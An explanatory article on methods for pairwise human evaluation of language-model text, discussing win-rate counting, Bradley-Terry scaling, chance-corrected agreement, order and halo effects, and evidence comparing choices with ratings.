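# Pairwise human judgements of generated text on relatability, helpfulness and memorability: design and pitfalls

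## What does a pairwise judgement on several criteria ask of an annotator?

In a pairwise judgement, an annotator chooses between two candidate texts, A and B, on a stated criterion, such as how memorable each text is. The annotator may be an expert, a paid crowd worker or one of the text's intended readers. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, trace the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgement of 1927 and to a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Researchers now ask people to make such judgements about text from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, describes these judgements as central to public leaderboards and curated benchmarks.

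Some of these studies compare two systems. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with teaching experience to compare an LLM tutor with human tutors in school mathematics. Other studies test a new method. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a procedure that rewrites over-explained passages in AI answers, then compared the results with real answers from question-and-answer sites. Developers also use the judgements as training data. The system in *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), which writes memory aids for vocabulary, learned from pairwise choices, ratings and data on what students had learned. Other studies use human answers to test an automatic evaluator, as in *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023).

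### One trial

In Pal Chowdhury and colleagues' trial, an annotator first saw a maths word problem and two tutoring conversations about it. Four more slides followed, one each on engagement, empathy, scaffolding (leading a student towards an answer without giving it away) and conciseness. Each slide repeated the problem and both conversations side by side, with a short description of the criterion and three options: left is better, right is better, both are equal. The screens contained no hint that one of the tutors might be a machine. The researchers randomised the sides because position alone can sway a choice. They cut every conversation to five turns after finding in internal tests that people went back and forth through longer ones and took far more time to choose.

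For each judgement, the annotator has to read a prompt and two texts, keep one definition in mind, and choose between the texts. They then have to compare the same two texts using a new definition, without letting their previous choice influence them.

Annotators may have little time for each judgement. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues gave each person 30 pairs and expected the batch to take 45 to 60 minutes, which is half a minute or less per answer, including reading. The trained raters in *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* spent about six minutes on each test case and gave three answers. Studies that report "human judgements" can therefore differ greatly in how much reading the annotators did.

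Is it worth asking more than one question about a pair? The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that it can be. Their 100 annotators said which of two answers looked more as if a real user had written it, and which one they would prefer to like or endorse. Answers that an LLM had written directly, without the new rewriting procedure, won 60.4% of the comparisons on preference and 6.7% on looking human. The texts and the people were the same, and the winner changed with the question. (Both questions sat on one page, and the researchers warn that answering one may have primed the other.)

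### An example with 100 concepts

Suppose that two systems, A and B, each explain the same 100 concepts by analogy. One prompt asks what the heart does. System A compares the heart to a pump, which is also the illustration that Bhavya, Palaguachi and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Analogy Evaluation Challenge*, use. System B compares it to a bus depot that sends full buses out on a loop and takes the empty ones back. The annotator sees both explanations in random order, without the systems' names, and answers three questions:

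- Relatability: which explanation connects better with your own experience or knowledge?
- Helpfulness: which explanation would do more to help a reader understand the heart?
- Memorability: which explanation are you more likely to remember?

Annotators answer A, B or unsure. Unsure means the annotator cannot tell which text is better, which is a weaker claim than calling them equal. Three annotators judge every pair, which gives 300 judgements per criterion and 900 in total.

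### Three questions of different kinds

Of the three questions, only the one on relatability is about something that has already happened, although all three look alike on the screen. After reading both texts, the annotator is the best authority on which one, if either, they related to. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026), older adults rated LLM-written health stories as more relatable when the stories drew on their own details, by 0.40 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.72). They explained their ratings by referring to themselves. One reader said it was "like someone was looking at my brain at my problems."

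It makes little sense to tell that reader they are wrong. But the annotators may not be the people the text is for, or they may answer a different question. The second risk arises because "relatability" has another common use. *FaST* (2025), a method for fitting a model to one person's preferences from little data, lists relatability as a text feature and defines it as the degree to which an explanation attempts to connect with everyday experience. Someone who has never waited at a bus depot can recognise system B's attempt and score it highly without feeling any connection.

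When annotators judge helpfulness, they predict how well a text will serve its readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines a helpful explanation as one that offers information that aids readers in fact-checking a claim. Twelve participants ranked explanations on this and other criteria. Researchers could test such helpfulness rankings by giving readers the explanations and counting how many claims they then check correctly, but they seldom do. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) distinguish intrinsic evaluation, which asks people about properties of a text, from extrinsic evaluation, which tests whether the system achieves its purpose. Of the 89 conference papers from 2018 that they surveyed, three included an extrinsic evaluation.

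A memorability judgement is also a prediction, about what the annotator or other people will remember. Checking it requires a memory test after a delay, so the evidence does not exist yet when the annotator chooses. A reader may feel sure on Monday that they will remember the bus depot and have forgotten it by Friday, and agreement among annotators on Monday would not reveal that.

When a study reports win rates for relatability, helpfulness and memorability, the first records annotators' reactions and the other two record their predictions. Each therefore needs a different check. Relatability needs annotators who resemble the intended readers, helpfulness needs a task, and memorability needs a test after a delay.

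How much the criteria overlap also depends on the kind of text. In *Exploring Automated Keyword Mnemonics Generation with Large Language Models via Overgenerate-and-Rank* (2024), teachers and students judged how useful memory aids were to language learners. A memory aid's only use is to be memorable, so helpfulness and memorability are nearly the same there. The guidelines in *Toward Improving Coherence and Diversity of Slogan Generation* (2021) combine "catchy" and "memorable" into one criterion, which is reasonable for slogans but would be a poor idea for explanations of the heart.

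No published study seems to have asked about exactly relatability, helpfulness and memorability together, so the trio should not be treated as a standard instrument. The closest design is probably in *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models*, where raters answered three questions about each anonymous pair, on quality, relevance and personalization. Studies of analogies use other criteria. Annotators in *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026) scored coherence, mapping quality and explanatory power. Bhavya and colleagues used seven criteria, including accessibility to the learner and the accuracy of the facts on each side of the comparison.

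Accuracy is not one of the three criteria, so System A could win on all of them with explanations that are wrong. Bernstein and Sibia (2026), in *Flawed but Memorable*, showed ten computing students analogies built on their own hobbies, next to generic technical explanations. Most found the analogies more engaging or memorable. Students who knew the hobby deeply also found structural flaws in the analogies, which took knowledge of the hobby to see. The study cannot separate the effect of personalization from that of using an analogy, but it shows that readers can find a text both memorable and faulty.

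### From answers to numbers

The main figure reported is usually the win rate, the share of judgements that favour one system. Analysts need to state how they count answers that favour neither. Suppose the 300 helpfulness judgements split into 165 for A, 105 for B and 30 unsure. A's win rate is 61% (165/270) if the analyst drops the unsure answers and 55% (165/300) if they stay in the total. Lee discards ties, uses only decisive judgements (those that pick A or B), and calls the win rate's distance from 50% the preference margin. But in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), a tie earns both systems a full point.

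The unit of counting matters too, and can matter more. Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote on each pair, then counted pairs. Suppose that in the analogy study A wins 60 concepts by two votes to one and B wins the other 40 by three votes to none. A's win rate is 60% if we count concepts but 40% if we count judgements, because A received only 120 of the 300 votes. Both figures are correct, but readers can hardly interpret a win rate without knowing which unit the report used.

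The Bradley-Terry model turns win rates into a scale. It gives each system a positive number for its strength, a for system A and b for system B, and sets

P(A beats B) = a/(a+b)

With two systems, the model adds nothing to the win rate, since a 60% win rate for A just means that a is 1.5 times b. It becomes useful with a third system. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the strengths are 2.25, 1.5 and 1, and the model predicts that A beats C in 2.25/3.25 of comparisons, or 69%, even if nobody has compared the two. The model assumes that one number per system is enough. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of strengths will fit. A study with three criteria also needs three separate sets of strengths, since a system can be strong on memorability and weak on helpfulness.

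None of this says whether the annotators saw the same thing. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer to the same pair. With three annotators there are three such comparisons per concept: a unanimous concept scores three out of three, and a two-to-one split scores one out of three. The trouble with the raw figure is that people who guess will also agree quite often. Kappa corrects for this:

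kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators agree 70% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.4. This means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

Chance agreement depends on how often annotators pick each option. Two annotators who each pick A half the time and B half the time will match by chance on 50% of pairs. If each picks A on 90% of pairs, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A raw agreement of 85% then gives a chance-corrected kappa of only about 0.17. This is a good reason to report both the percentage and the corrected figure, as van der Lee and colleagues advise. Of the papers with a human evaluation in their survey, only one in eight reported any agreement statistic, and most of the values lay between 0.3 and 0.5. The raters in *Automated Evaluation of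 Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* agreed at 0.65 on quality, 0.61 on relevance and 0.63 on personalization. If those are raw shares, with two options and chance agreement at 50%, the kappas would be between about 0.2 and 0.3.

### Repeating an answer and being right

Agreement is evidence that judgements are reliable, meaning repeatable. Reliable judgements may still not be valid, because they may not measure what the researchers say they measure. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

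Reliability also includes self-consistency, which is how often an annotator gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two chatbot responses they would prefer to receive, and some repeated the task in a later session. Across 75 repeated comparisons, they favoured the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". People can disagree with themselves about as much as with each other, at least when the difference is small, so it would be wrong to attribute all disagreement between annotators to differences in taste.

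Checking the validity of judgements requires a measure independent of them. A pilot in *You had me at hello* (2012) used labels derived from the film site IMDb. Six people saw pairs of film quotes of the same length, from the same character and film, and picked the more memorable quote in each pair. Their choices matched the labels 78% of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 58% to 100%. The average is well above chance, but six people is a very small sample, and a label from a film site doesn't test what any particular viewer remembers.

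High agreement can hide a validity problem, because raters can give similar scores even when it is unclear what the scores measure. In a preliminary study by Bhavya and colleagues, two researchers scored 50 analogies on four criteria. Usefulness had the highest agreement (0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance), but the team dropped it. After examining the remaining disagreements, they judged usefulness highly subjective because it covered several things at once, and they replaced it with narrower criteria, such as whether the analogy covers the important details of the concept.

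Pal Chowdhury and colleagues could compare judgements of conciseness with the length of the conversations. The LLM tutor won on conciseness 74% of the time when its conversation was the shorter of the two, but the human tutor won only 40% of the time when theirs was shorter. Some of that gap may come from the five-turn cut, if the lengths refer to whole conversations that the annotators never saw. The annotators may also have taken "concise" to mean something other than "short".

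## Why ask for a choice between two texts instead of a score for each?

Annotators can choose between two texts without sharing a standard for scores. If they instead rated one text at a time, say from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, they would need to agree on what a 4 means. Some people also avoid the ends of any scale, and some give everything high scores. One annotator might give the pump analogy a 5 and another a 3, but both could still prefer it to the bus depot.

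### Three paired experiments from 2010

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) tested whether choosing works better in practice. The test used three kinds of computer-generated text: Wikipedia introductions in which systems had picked the words referring to people, wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and short phrases that identify one picture in a set. For each kind, one group of annotators scored single texts on clarity and fluency. Another group saw two texts at a time and moved a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference.

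The table shows agreement between annotators, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and the number of pairs of systems that differed significantly.

| Texts and criterion | Agreement: scores | Agreement: choices | Significant differences: scores | Significant differences: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 0.54 | 0.72 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 0.76 | 0.73 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
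| Forecasts, clarity | 0.50 | 0.63 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
| Forecasts, fluency | 0.53 | 0.54 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
| Pictures, clarity | 0.47 | 0.57 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Pictures, fluency | 0.68 | 0.65 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

Choosing between two texts improved agreement on clarity every time, but made little difference on fluency. Belz and Kow could measure self-consistency only for the Wikipedia texts. On clarity, it rose from 0.53 with scores to 0.69 with choices, while on fluency it barely changed (0.72 and 0.71). They suspect that annotators found clarity harder than fluency to score in isolation. Relatability and memorability are probably hard to score in isolation too, so choosing may also help with those qualities.

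The counts of significant differences are weaker evidence, because the choice versions often had more data. Annotators completed 1,210 choice trials and 484 score trials for the forecasts, and 3,136 choice trials and 896 score trials for the pictures. Only the Wikipedia experiments had equal numbers (300 each). In those, choices found significant differences between seven more pairs of systems than scores did on clarity, and three fewer on fluency.

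In the picture experiment, annotators scored phrases on a slider with no numbers, so they had no shared standard. Their clarity scores varied more with who was scoring than with which system had written the phrase. When annotators compared two phrases instead, the individual annotator no longer had a significant effect on clarity judgements.

### Does the advantage hold up?

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for choosing in a study of 51 lawyers. An LLM wrote legal work at three intended levels of quality, and the lawyers scored some outputs against a detailed rubric and made pairwise choices between others. Rankings based on choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rubric scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

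Single choices were much less reliable than the 0.908 correlation suggests. They favoured the output intended to be better 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% when rubric scores were compared. The correlation was high because it pooled about 50 choices per task. The better outputs were also longer. After collecting 300 more choices with the lengths reversed, the researchers estimated that about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of this association may be legitimate, since careful legal work often takes more words.

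Professional translators gained much less from choosing. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing between two translations with marking the errors in one translation at a time. Choosing raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) only from 0.22 to 0.24 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.24 for English to German. When translators marked errors in two translations side by side, agreement reached 0.25 and 0.36, respectively. The researchers had picked systems of similar quality, which makes agreement difficult. Still, the results suggest that showing two texts together isn't enough to raise agreement much, and that annotators also need a reason to read both closely.

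### What an average score assumes

Even if annotators score consistently, the average score may not reflect what they prefer. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) treats a score as an estimate of utility, an economist's term for the benefit someone gets from a thing. Averaging then requires the steps on the scale to be equal, so that going from 2 to 3 adds as much utility as going from 4 to 5. It also requires annotators to agree on what the top and bottom of the scale stand for. Finally, it assumes that they care about a system's average, which isn't true of someone who would reject the system over a single offensive answer.

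Suppose three annotators score the two explanations of the heart:

| Annotator | System A | System B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | B |
| Mean | 3.00 | 3.67 | |

B has the higher mean, although two of the three annotators prefer A. The third annotator may feel four times as strongly as the others, in which case that opinion deserves the extra weight it gets in the mean, or may just use more of the scale. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

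Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that whole-number scores can reverse a single annotator's preference, even when the steps on that annotator's scale are equal. Suppose an annotator values system A's explanations of three concepts at 3.9, 3.9 and 3.0, and system B's at 3.1 each. A is better on average (3.6 against 3.1) and on two of the three concepts. If the annotator rounds each value up to a whole number, A gets 4, 4 and 3 while B gets 4, 4 and 4, so B has the higher mean score. This can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart, but new systems are often that close to the ones they are meant to replace.

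In one experiment, 90 crowd workers scored stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The researchers expected five results, such as a larger version of GPT-3 beating the next smaller one. Mean scores showed two of these results, while the researchers' own method showed all five. Their method asks annotators to read several stories from each system and then estimate the probability that one system is the better writer.

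This is evidence against averaging scores, but the experiment did not test choosing between single texts, so it does not support that method. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also criticise choosing between texts, because a system can win most pairs and still be the worse one to use. System A might explain 90 of 100 concepts slightly better than System B, get the other ten dangerously wrong, and still win 90% of the pairs.

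### Ranking analogies

*Teaching Through Analogies* provides the closest evidence for explanations by analogy. Its seven annotators saw three candidate analogies for each of 15 concepts. They scored each analogy from 1 to 3 on coherence, mapping quality and explanatory power, then ranked the three by overall usefulness for learning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the same analogies.

The researchers' figures only partly support their conclusion that the model matches human rankings better than human scores. The model's correlation with the annotators' rankings averages about 0.50, which is higher than its correlation with their scores for coherence (0.37) and mapping (0.34), but not for explanatory power (0.51). Correlations with individual annotators' rankings ranged from 0.13 to 0.71. The researchers asked the model for scores and describe its ranking as "implicit", so they did not test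 how well it ranks when asked to.

None of this shows that people are better at ranking than at scoring. Agreement among the annotators is more relevant to that question, and it was higher for rankings (0.48) than for scores (0.34 to 0.38). This fits Belz and Kow's results on clarity. However, the annotators ranked for overall usefulness but did not score for it, so the difference could come from the question instead of the format. The agreement figures may also be on different scales, since the methods section lists Kendall's W for rankings and Krippendorff's alpha for scores.

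### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two texts doesn't measure how good either text is. If system A wins 70% of the judgements on relatability, readers may have related closely to both systems' explanations or to hardly any of them. System A can also win on memorability even if readers soon forget both texts.

A system's result also depends on what it is compared with, since winning 60% of comparisons against a weak system means less than winning 60% against a strong one. In the Wikipedia experiment, Belz and Kow compared every system only with the human-written original, and they think this may partly explain why choices did worse on fluency there. Comparing every system with every other avoids the problem but requires many pairings, 55 for their 11 sources of forecasts.

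A text could also seem better or worse because of the one next to it. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored up to four translations on one screen. On a 100-point scale, a translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was next to it. This effect is tiny compared with the gap of more than 16 points between the best and worst systems.

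A more serious worry is that annotators may reward differences they notice only because they see both texts. Suppose one explanation of the heart mentions the valves and the other does not. An annotator comparing the two will see the omission, but a learner who gets only the shorter explanation may not notice it. Penalising the omission is a mistake only if the valves don't matter. Song and colleagues found that comparing Chinese-to-English translations side by side exposed real errors that annotators had overlooked when they saw one translation at a time.

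In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found that on ordinary answers, four of five LLM judges agreed with human preferences more often when they compared two answers than when they scored each separately. But on pairs where the worse answer looked good but failed to follow the instruction, all five did better with separate scores. In 64 of 100 mistaken choices, the judge correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer and still chose it. People may behave differently, though the researchers cite older psychology experiments in which people also simplified complex decisions by using less of the information.

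The format can affect which system wins. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), human ratings and choices gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs. Most of these were ties under one method and wins under the other, but in 14% of all pairs the two methods favoured opposite texts. Much of the disagreement is probably noise, since a fourth annotator's choices matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit for some ties.

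Their other result is harder to attribute to noise. They built two improved versions of a chatbot, one using ratings and one using choices. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-based version gained 11.2 percentage points in win rate over the original and the rating-based version gained 5.3. When people judged by rating, the choice-based version gained 4.3 points and the rating-based version gained 5.0.

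### Order effects

Reading order can sway a choice, as can a text's position on the screen. Order matters especially for helpfulness, because someone who has just learned how the heart works from one explanation reads the next one with that knowledge.

Suppose annotators pick the left-hand text out of habit in 20% of judgements and prefer text A in 70% of the rest. A's win rate is 76% if it is always on the left and 56% if it is always on the right. If A is on each side half the time, its win rate is 66%. Balancing the sides stops position from favouring either text, but because of the habit, the win rate is still closer to 50% than the 70% preference is.

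Randomising the side for each judgement makes the split only roughly even. Over 300 judgements, A will usually be on the left between 44% and 56% of the time, which in this example moves its win rate by about one point either way. Over 30 judgements, the shift could be almost four points.

With full counterbalancing, every pair appears equally often in both orders. This is impossible with three annotators per pair, but with four, two can see each order. Researchers can also show both orders to the same person. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), human annotators judged 15 pairs and the same 15 reversed, which let the researchers calculate each person's bias. This doubles the work, though, and people may remember their first answer.

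Counterbalancing also makes it easy to check for position bias. If every pair appears in both orders, each position should win half the time, as *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) explains. If the left-hand text wins 58% of a large set of judgements, position is affecting the answers.

Randomising the order is probably enough for most studies. Zouhar and colleagues found very little difference in scores between screen positions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested model judges and found that putting the score options in random order worked almost as well as balancing them exactly, while a fixed order did worse with strongly biased judges. Counterbalancing is more worthwhile in a small study, or when the researchers want to measure the bias itself.

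### When to collect both

A choice is enough when the only question is which of two systems is better and both are known to be acceptable. Researchers should add scores if both systems might be bad, if someone has to decide whether to use the texts, or if they want to compare the results with those of a later study.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines choices with ratings. Fifteen experts compared and rated 150 Chinese paintings, and they agreed more in their choices (Kendall's W = 0.795) than in their ratings (0.697). The researchers used the choices to put the paintings in order. They then used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points to place the rest on a scale from 1 to 5.

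A simpler option is to ask for both scores and a choice. For *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, annotators scored each of two answers from 1 to 5 and then chose between them, with graded options such as "slightly better". Zouhar and colleagues collected only scores but showed several translations together. Showing two translations instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 to 55 seconds, but it also made annotators less consistent. Their repeated scores for the same translation differed by 14.1 points on average, up from 9.7. The researchers recommend showing three at a time, which was about as fast as two and reduced the difference to 10.5.

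The analogy study might need only one additional yes-or-no question about each explanation, such as whether it would help a learner at all. Annotators should answer it before they see the other explanation, so that the comparison can't influence the answer. The answer may still influence the choice that follows, because people like to be consistent. If researchers want to check ratings and choices against each other, as they could in the study of vocabulary mnemonics, it is safer to collect them from different people.

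## Can annotators keep the criteria apart?

Annotators can only partly keep criteria apart, and they do worse when the criteria are hard to judge or sound alike. The main obstacle is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences answers on separate criteria. Someone who enjoys the bus depot explanation may call it more relatable, more helpful and more memorable without considering each question on its own.

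### How liking can produce a win on memorability

Suppose annotators like system A's explanation better in 60% of judgements, but the two systems' explanations are in fact equally memorable. Memorability is hard to judge, so annotators copy their overall liking on 80% of the memorability answers and guess on the other 20%. A's expected win rate on memorability is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%

Annotators favoured A in 174 of 300 judgements. If they had no preference and answered independently, fewer than one study in 100 would produce a split this uneven, so most analysts would call it significant. They would be right that annotators favoured A but wrong about why, and collecting more judgements would make them more confident in the wrong explanation.

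The halo effect can also hide a real difference. Suppose annotators like A's explanations better 60% of the time, but B's are more memorable, and annotators who think about the memorability question choose B 60% of the time. If 80% of the memorability answers still repeat which explanation the annotator liked better, A's win rate for memorability is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%, so A wins even though its explanations are less memorable.

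If there is also no true difference on relatability or helpfulness, and annotators answer those questions in the same way, A wins all three criteria with 58%. The researchers then report three wins when they have only one finding, that people liked A. Any two criteria would get the same answer 82% of the time, because annotators copy both answers in 64% of cases and match by luck in half of the rest. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve this, because the correction guards against chance results, not against three questions measuring the same preference.

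The 80% is made up, and nobody knows the real figure.

### Experiments with people

*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) tested whether asking about each criterion separately helps. The study used 100 short texts from each of three systems that turned lists of facts into sentences. Three crowd workers per text judged informativeness (does the text give all the useful facts?), naturalness (could a native speaker have produced it?) and overall quality. In one setup, workers judged all three criteria in a single task, with the list of facts in view. In the other, each criterion had its own task, and the workers judging naturalness did not see the facts.

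The researchers tried three rating methods: a six-point scale, magnitude estimation (scoring a text relative to a reference text with a fixed score), and their own RankME, which adds a direct comparison of the systems' texts. The table shows how strongly the criteria correlated when workers judged them together and then separately.

| Correlation between | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
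|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 → −0.01 | 0.44 → −0.03 | 0.28 → −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 → −0.18 | 0.03 → −0.07 | 0.09 → −0.08 |

The researchers conclude that asking about each criterion separately can minimise the correlations, but their figures support this only in part. The link between naturalness and quality disappeared, but the link between informativeness and quality grew stronger with all three methods. They suspect the latter grew because workers saw the facts when judging both criteria. If so, what annotators see may matter as much as how many questions they answer at once. Workers judged naturalness both separately and without seeing the facts, so the experiment can't show which change removed its link with quality.

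Agreement is a stronger reason to use separate tasks, since it rose in eight of nine comparisons. Agreement on quality rose from 0.02 to 0.41 on the six-point scale and from 0.10 to 0.68 with RankME (1 is perfect agreement). The exception was informativeness on the six-point scale, where agreement fell from 0.93 to 0.78.

In the joint setup, workers using the six-point scale hardly agreed with each other about naturalness (0.07) or quality (0.02), yet the two criteria correlated at 0.54, which looks very much like a halo effect. If the workers had all been responding to the same features of the texts, they should have agreed more. Each worker may instead have formed a personal impression and used it for both answers, or had a habit of scoring high or low. Asking workers to choose between two texts removes the effect of that habit, but they can still base both answers on one impression.

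These systems are now history, and the workers were mostly scoring texts. The tutor comparison by Pal Chowdhury and colleagues is more recent and used pairwise judgements. Its 35 annotators saw one criterion per screen, but their answers on engagement, empathy, scaffolding and conciseness were still correlated. One person's answers to the four questions also agreed with each other more than different people's answers to the same question did. (The researchers offer this only as an illustration, because they used the agreement statistic in a way it was not designed for.)

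Another of their results suggests the same thing. The human tutors had labelled the purpose of each message they wrote, so the researchers could count how many were meant as scaffolding. They scored each pair from −5, if all five annotators preferred the human tutor, to +5, if all five preferred the LLM. The table shows the average scores.

| Scaffolding messages from the human tutor | None | One | Two | Three |
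|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 7 | 51 | 116 | 36 |
| Score on scaffolding | 1.86 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 1.28 |
| Score on empathy | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 1.39 |
| Score on engagement | 1.00 | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Score on conciseness | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 1.28 |

Seven pairs are too few to say much about tutors who sent no scaffolding messages. In the other pairs, the human tutors did worst on scaffolding, and on every other criterion, in the conversations where they had tried hardest to scaffold. Something about these conversations seems to have made annotators judge the tutors less favourably overall. The researchers don't know what it was, and the group is small, at 36 pairs.

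### Experiments with model judges

LLMs that evaluate text have a similar problem. In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) tested ten models on news summaries, review summaries, conversations and stories. For each criterion, they separated texts that people had scored similarly on every criterion from texts with contrasting scores, such as a relevant but incoherent summary. A model that is swayed by the other criteria should match the human scores less closely on the texts with contrasting scores.

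Every model showed a significant gap between the groups on at least some criteria. One model's reasoning about a summary's relevance included the criticism "somewhat disjointed", which concerns coherence.

Telling three models to ignore the other criteria barely changed the average gap (in hundredths of a correlation), which went from 18.3 to 18.6, from 16.1 to 16.3 and from 16.4 to 16.1. Scoring all the criteria at once widened the gap in two of the models and narrowed it in the third. Deleting the irrelevant remarks from a model's written reasoning and having it score the text again cut the gap by 1.9 to 2.5 hundredths.

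These results come from models that scored one text at a time, so they can't be applied directly to people or to pairwise judgements. Li and Chaturvedi think the human annotators were less affected, because the annotators agreed with each other about equally well on both groups of texts. This is weak evidence, since annotators who share an overall impression of a text will also agree with each other. A halo effect in the human scores would also be hard to detect when those scores are the standard for everything else.

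### When criteria go together for good reasons

Criteria can correlate even when annotators keep them apart. A reader who can't follow an explanation will get little help from it and probably won't remember much of it. A familiar comparison may make an explanation of the heart easier to understand, so a more relatable explanation may also be more helpful. If system A's explanations are clear and system B's are muddled, A should win on several criteria. A study that found no correlation at all between the criteria would be suspicious.

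Criteria can also overlap because of how researchers define them. *RankME* told workers to consider fluency and adequacy when judging quality. These are other names for naturalness and informativeness, so some correlation was built in. The overlap was worse in an earlier study by the same group, *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), which defined "quality" as grammatical correctness and fluency. Workers probably could not judge that without also judging whether a native speaker could have produced the text.

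Two criteria can be related even when their scores have a low correlation. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes an analysis of summaries from 2004 in which language quality had almost no correlation with how well a summary covered its source. Yet only summaries with good language achieved high coverage. A single correlation is a poor way to detect that one quality is necessary but not sufficient for another.

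Researchers can look for a halo effect by including a few pairs that differ in only one respect. For example, they could pair the pump explanation with a copy that adds a warm opening sentence unrelated to the heart. Annotators who are thinking only about helpfulness should split about evenly or say they are unsure. If a large majority choose the friendlier version, its warmth is probably affecting their judgements of helpfulness.

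Asking annotators for an overall preference and then removing its influence statistically is riskier. They may prefer one text because it is more memorable, and the adjustment would then remove a real difference in memorability.

### Four ways to lay out the questions

| Layout | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All questions on one page, with an instruction to treat them separately | Confusing the definitions, since annotators can compare them | Annotators see their last answer and repeat it |
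| One criterion per screen | Repeating an answer that is still in view | Annotators remember their last answer |
| Overall choice first, then locked | Detailed questions changing the overall choice | Annotators make the detailed answers fit the overall choice |
| Different annotators for each criterion | Repeating one's own answers | Each annotator still has an overall impression |

Zhang and colleagues asked annotators on a single page which answer looked human and which they preferred. The majority picked different texts for the two questions on 44% to 57% of pairs, depending on how the AI answers had been written. These figures are hard to interpret without the win rates, which determine how often the majority would pick different texts if the two questions were unrelated. The AI answers written without any examples or rewriting won 6.7% of pairs on looking human and 60.4% on preference.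 At those rates, the majority would differ on 59% of pairs if the questions were unrelated, and it actually differed on 57%. For the other two sets of AI answers, the expected figure was also about 57%, but the actual figures were 46% and 44%.

The two answers were nearly unrelated in one set and moderately linked in the others. The study doesn't show whether the instruction to treat the questions separately helped, because every annotator received it. The annotators also had an easier task than they would in an analogy study, because looking human and being likeable are quite different qualities. Helpfulness and memorability are close enough that annotators may confuse them without noticing.

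With one criterion per screen, the order of the screens matters. In the tutor comparison, annotators answered all four questions about a pair before moving on, so they had given their previous answer only seconds earlier. Researchers could instead ask annotators to judge every pair on relatability, then go through the pairs again for helpfulness. This takes longer because annotators have to reread the texts, but they are less likely to remember what they chose.

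In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,900 people compared recordings of computer-generated speech in ten Indian languages. Listeners first chose the better recording overall, or said that both were good or both bad. They saw questions on six qualities, such as expressiveness and noise, only after submitting this answer, which they could not change. The researchers locked the overall choice to capture an immediate reaction and stop people from rationalising it afterwards.

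The layout stops the detailed questions from influencing the overall choice, but it may make the overall choice more likely to influence the detailed answers, since listeners have just committed themselves to a winner. Anand and colleagues trained a model that predicted the overall choice from the six detailed answers with 86.1% accuracy on languages it had not been trained on. They take this as a sign that listeners rely on stable criteria, but listeners who picked a favourite and then favoured it on every detailed question would produce the same result. For a study of three separate criteria, locking the overall choice first is probably the wrong order.

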